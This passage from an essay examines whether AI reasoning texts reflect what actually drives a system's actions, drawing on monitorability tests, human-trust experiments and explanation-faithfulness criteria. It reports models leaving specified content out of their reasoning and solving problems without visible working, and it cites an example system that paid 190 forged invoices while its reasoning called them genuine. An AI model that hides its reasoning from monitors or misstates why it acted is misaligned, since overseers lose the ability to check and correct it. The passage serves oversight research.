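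The argument from necessity also covers fewer tasks as models improve. On 2 December 2026, AISI published results from its tests of new models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without an instruction.

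AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A monitor doesn't have to rely on the text alone, since developers typically have one advanced model review both the actions and the reasoning of another, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the invoice example, such a monitor could catch the 190 forgeries that the chain described as genuine and then paid, by checking the payments themselves.

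### When the overseer is a person

People who read rationales may trust a system more without judging it any better. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who acted as hiring managers. Each person saw ratings of education and experience for 40 candidates and, for 20 of them, also a rating of personality, the best guide to the right decision. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told them so. People decided, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision, with a small payment for each correct one. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

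When people had the personality rating, their final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without the AI's reasoning, 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. Having the rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. The reasoning contained nothing about personality, so it gave them no grounds for discounting the rating. The effect is modest, but the sample is large and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

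A smaller experiment gave more mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and each person saw one of five kinds of explanation.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
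|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without a chain of thought. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought lead people to accept answers whether or not they are right. People accepted about 4 more wrong answers per 100 judgements when they saw the one-sided argument, but that difference could easily be chance.

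The difference was larger on the question about understanding. People rated the one-sided argument as helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought, even though a different model had written the argument after seeing the answer. So when readers feel that a text helped them understand a decision, that is poor evidence that the text played any part in it.

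People also tend to overlook what a rationale leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgement each, about a picture and a short scenario, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted flaw. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction, 66.3% with an invented detail, 39.4% with a missing step, and 15.5% with sound reasoning. Confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by nearly 40%, but hardly affected how much people agreed with the judgement or trusted the system. A rationale that omits the real cause of a decision may be even harder to catch, because the remaining steps can still fit together.

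### Correcting behaviour by editing the text

An overseer can change an action by rewriting the rationale only if the text has a content effect. If a clerk changes "This looks genuine" to "This looks forged", the edit will usually stop the payment in the chain but never in the fork. The clerk can't tell from the original 95% match which system the company has.

The rationale's effect on the action must also hold with the system's normal inputs. Correct reasoning helped DeepThinkVLA when its instruction was wrong, but more accurate reasoning didn't help when the instruction was right.

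To help a developer repair the model, a rationale needn't have caused the action, but it has to name the feature that misled the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a developer may use an explanation to find which irrelevant feature was responsible, and that an unfaithful explanation can misdirect the repair. An engineer who believed the fork's text would work on how the system reads letterheads, which would improve the text but leave every payment unchanged.

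### Assigning reasons and blame

An overseer needs evidence that the stated reason affected the action before concluding that the system acted for that reason. Editing the rationale can show that the text had an effect, but testing whether a car slowed for a pedestrian requires removing the pedestrian from the scene. The overseer also needs to know whether the rationale left out a more important cause, as the thyroid diagnoses did.

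The reason for a single action is harder to establish than the reason for a pattern of actions. As *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out, a model that gives the expected answer after a change to its input might have given the same answer without the change. If a model diagnoses 50 of 100 patients correctly when it knows their sex and 40 when it doesn't, at least 10 of the 50 correct diagnoses depended on that information, but the figures don't show which ones. An auditor could fairly report that the model relies on sex, yet be unable to tell a particular patient whether it affected her diagnosis.

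In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state its principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A reason that merely predicts refusals isn't enough. The law is partly meant to discourage discrimination, and if predictive reasons were allowed, a lender could cite an innocent factor when the real basis was the applicant's race or sex.

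Shanklin and colleagues show that even people who agree that an explanation must be accurate can disagree about which explanation is best. They study explanations that give each input feature a weight or pick out the most important features. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations by three criteria from the research literature:

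- *Infidelity* is the average squared error when the weights serve as predictions of these four drops. Lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* is the drop in the score when only the two features with the highest weights remain. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those two features are removed and the others remain. Higher is better.

| Weights in the explanation | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
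|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion favours a different explanation of the same output, though none of the explanations contains a measurement error. The weights in the top row exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, but the two features with the highest weights produce almost none of the score without the others. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be accurate does not determine what it claims, and that whoever chooses a criterion has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

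The purpose narrows the choice but may not settle it. Suppose late payments add 3 points to an applicant's risk score and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points together, but neither adds anything alone. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would assign 2 points to each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the late payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting only the figure for credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

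Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If the 4 points applied when *either* factor was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, so neither would get any weight in the ranking. The two factors would be redundant causes, like the arsonists' matches.

Written rationales raise a further disagreement, which Shanklin and colleagues treat as a dispute about what accuracy means. The criteria they compare all test an explanation against the model's response to changed inputs, but they note that someone might instead call an explanation faithful only if the model's computation runs through it. An auditor of the invoice checkers could face this dispute if the fork's text generator learned to cite the new account number. The rationale would then correctly explain why the system held the invoice, but editing it would still have no effect on the payment. It would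 satisfy a law that requires the true reason, though it wouldn't help a clerk who wanted to release the money by correcting the text.
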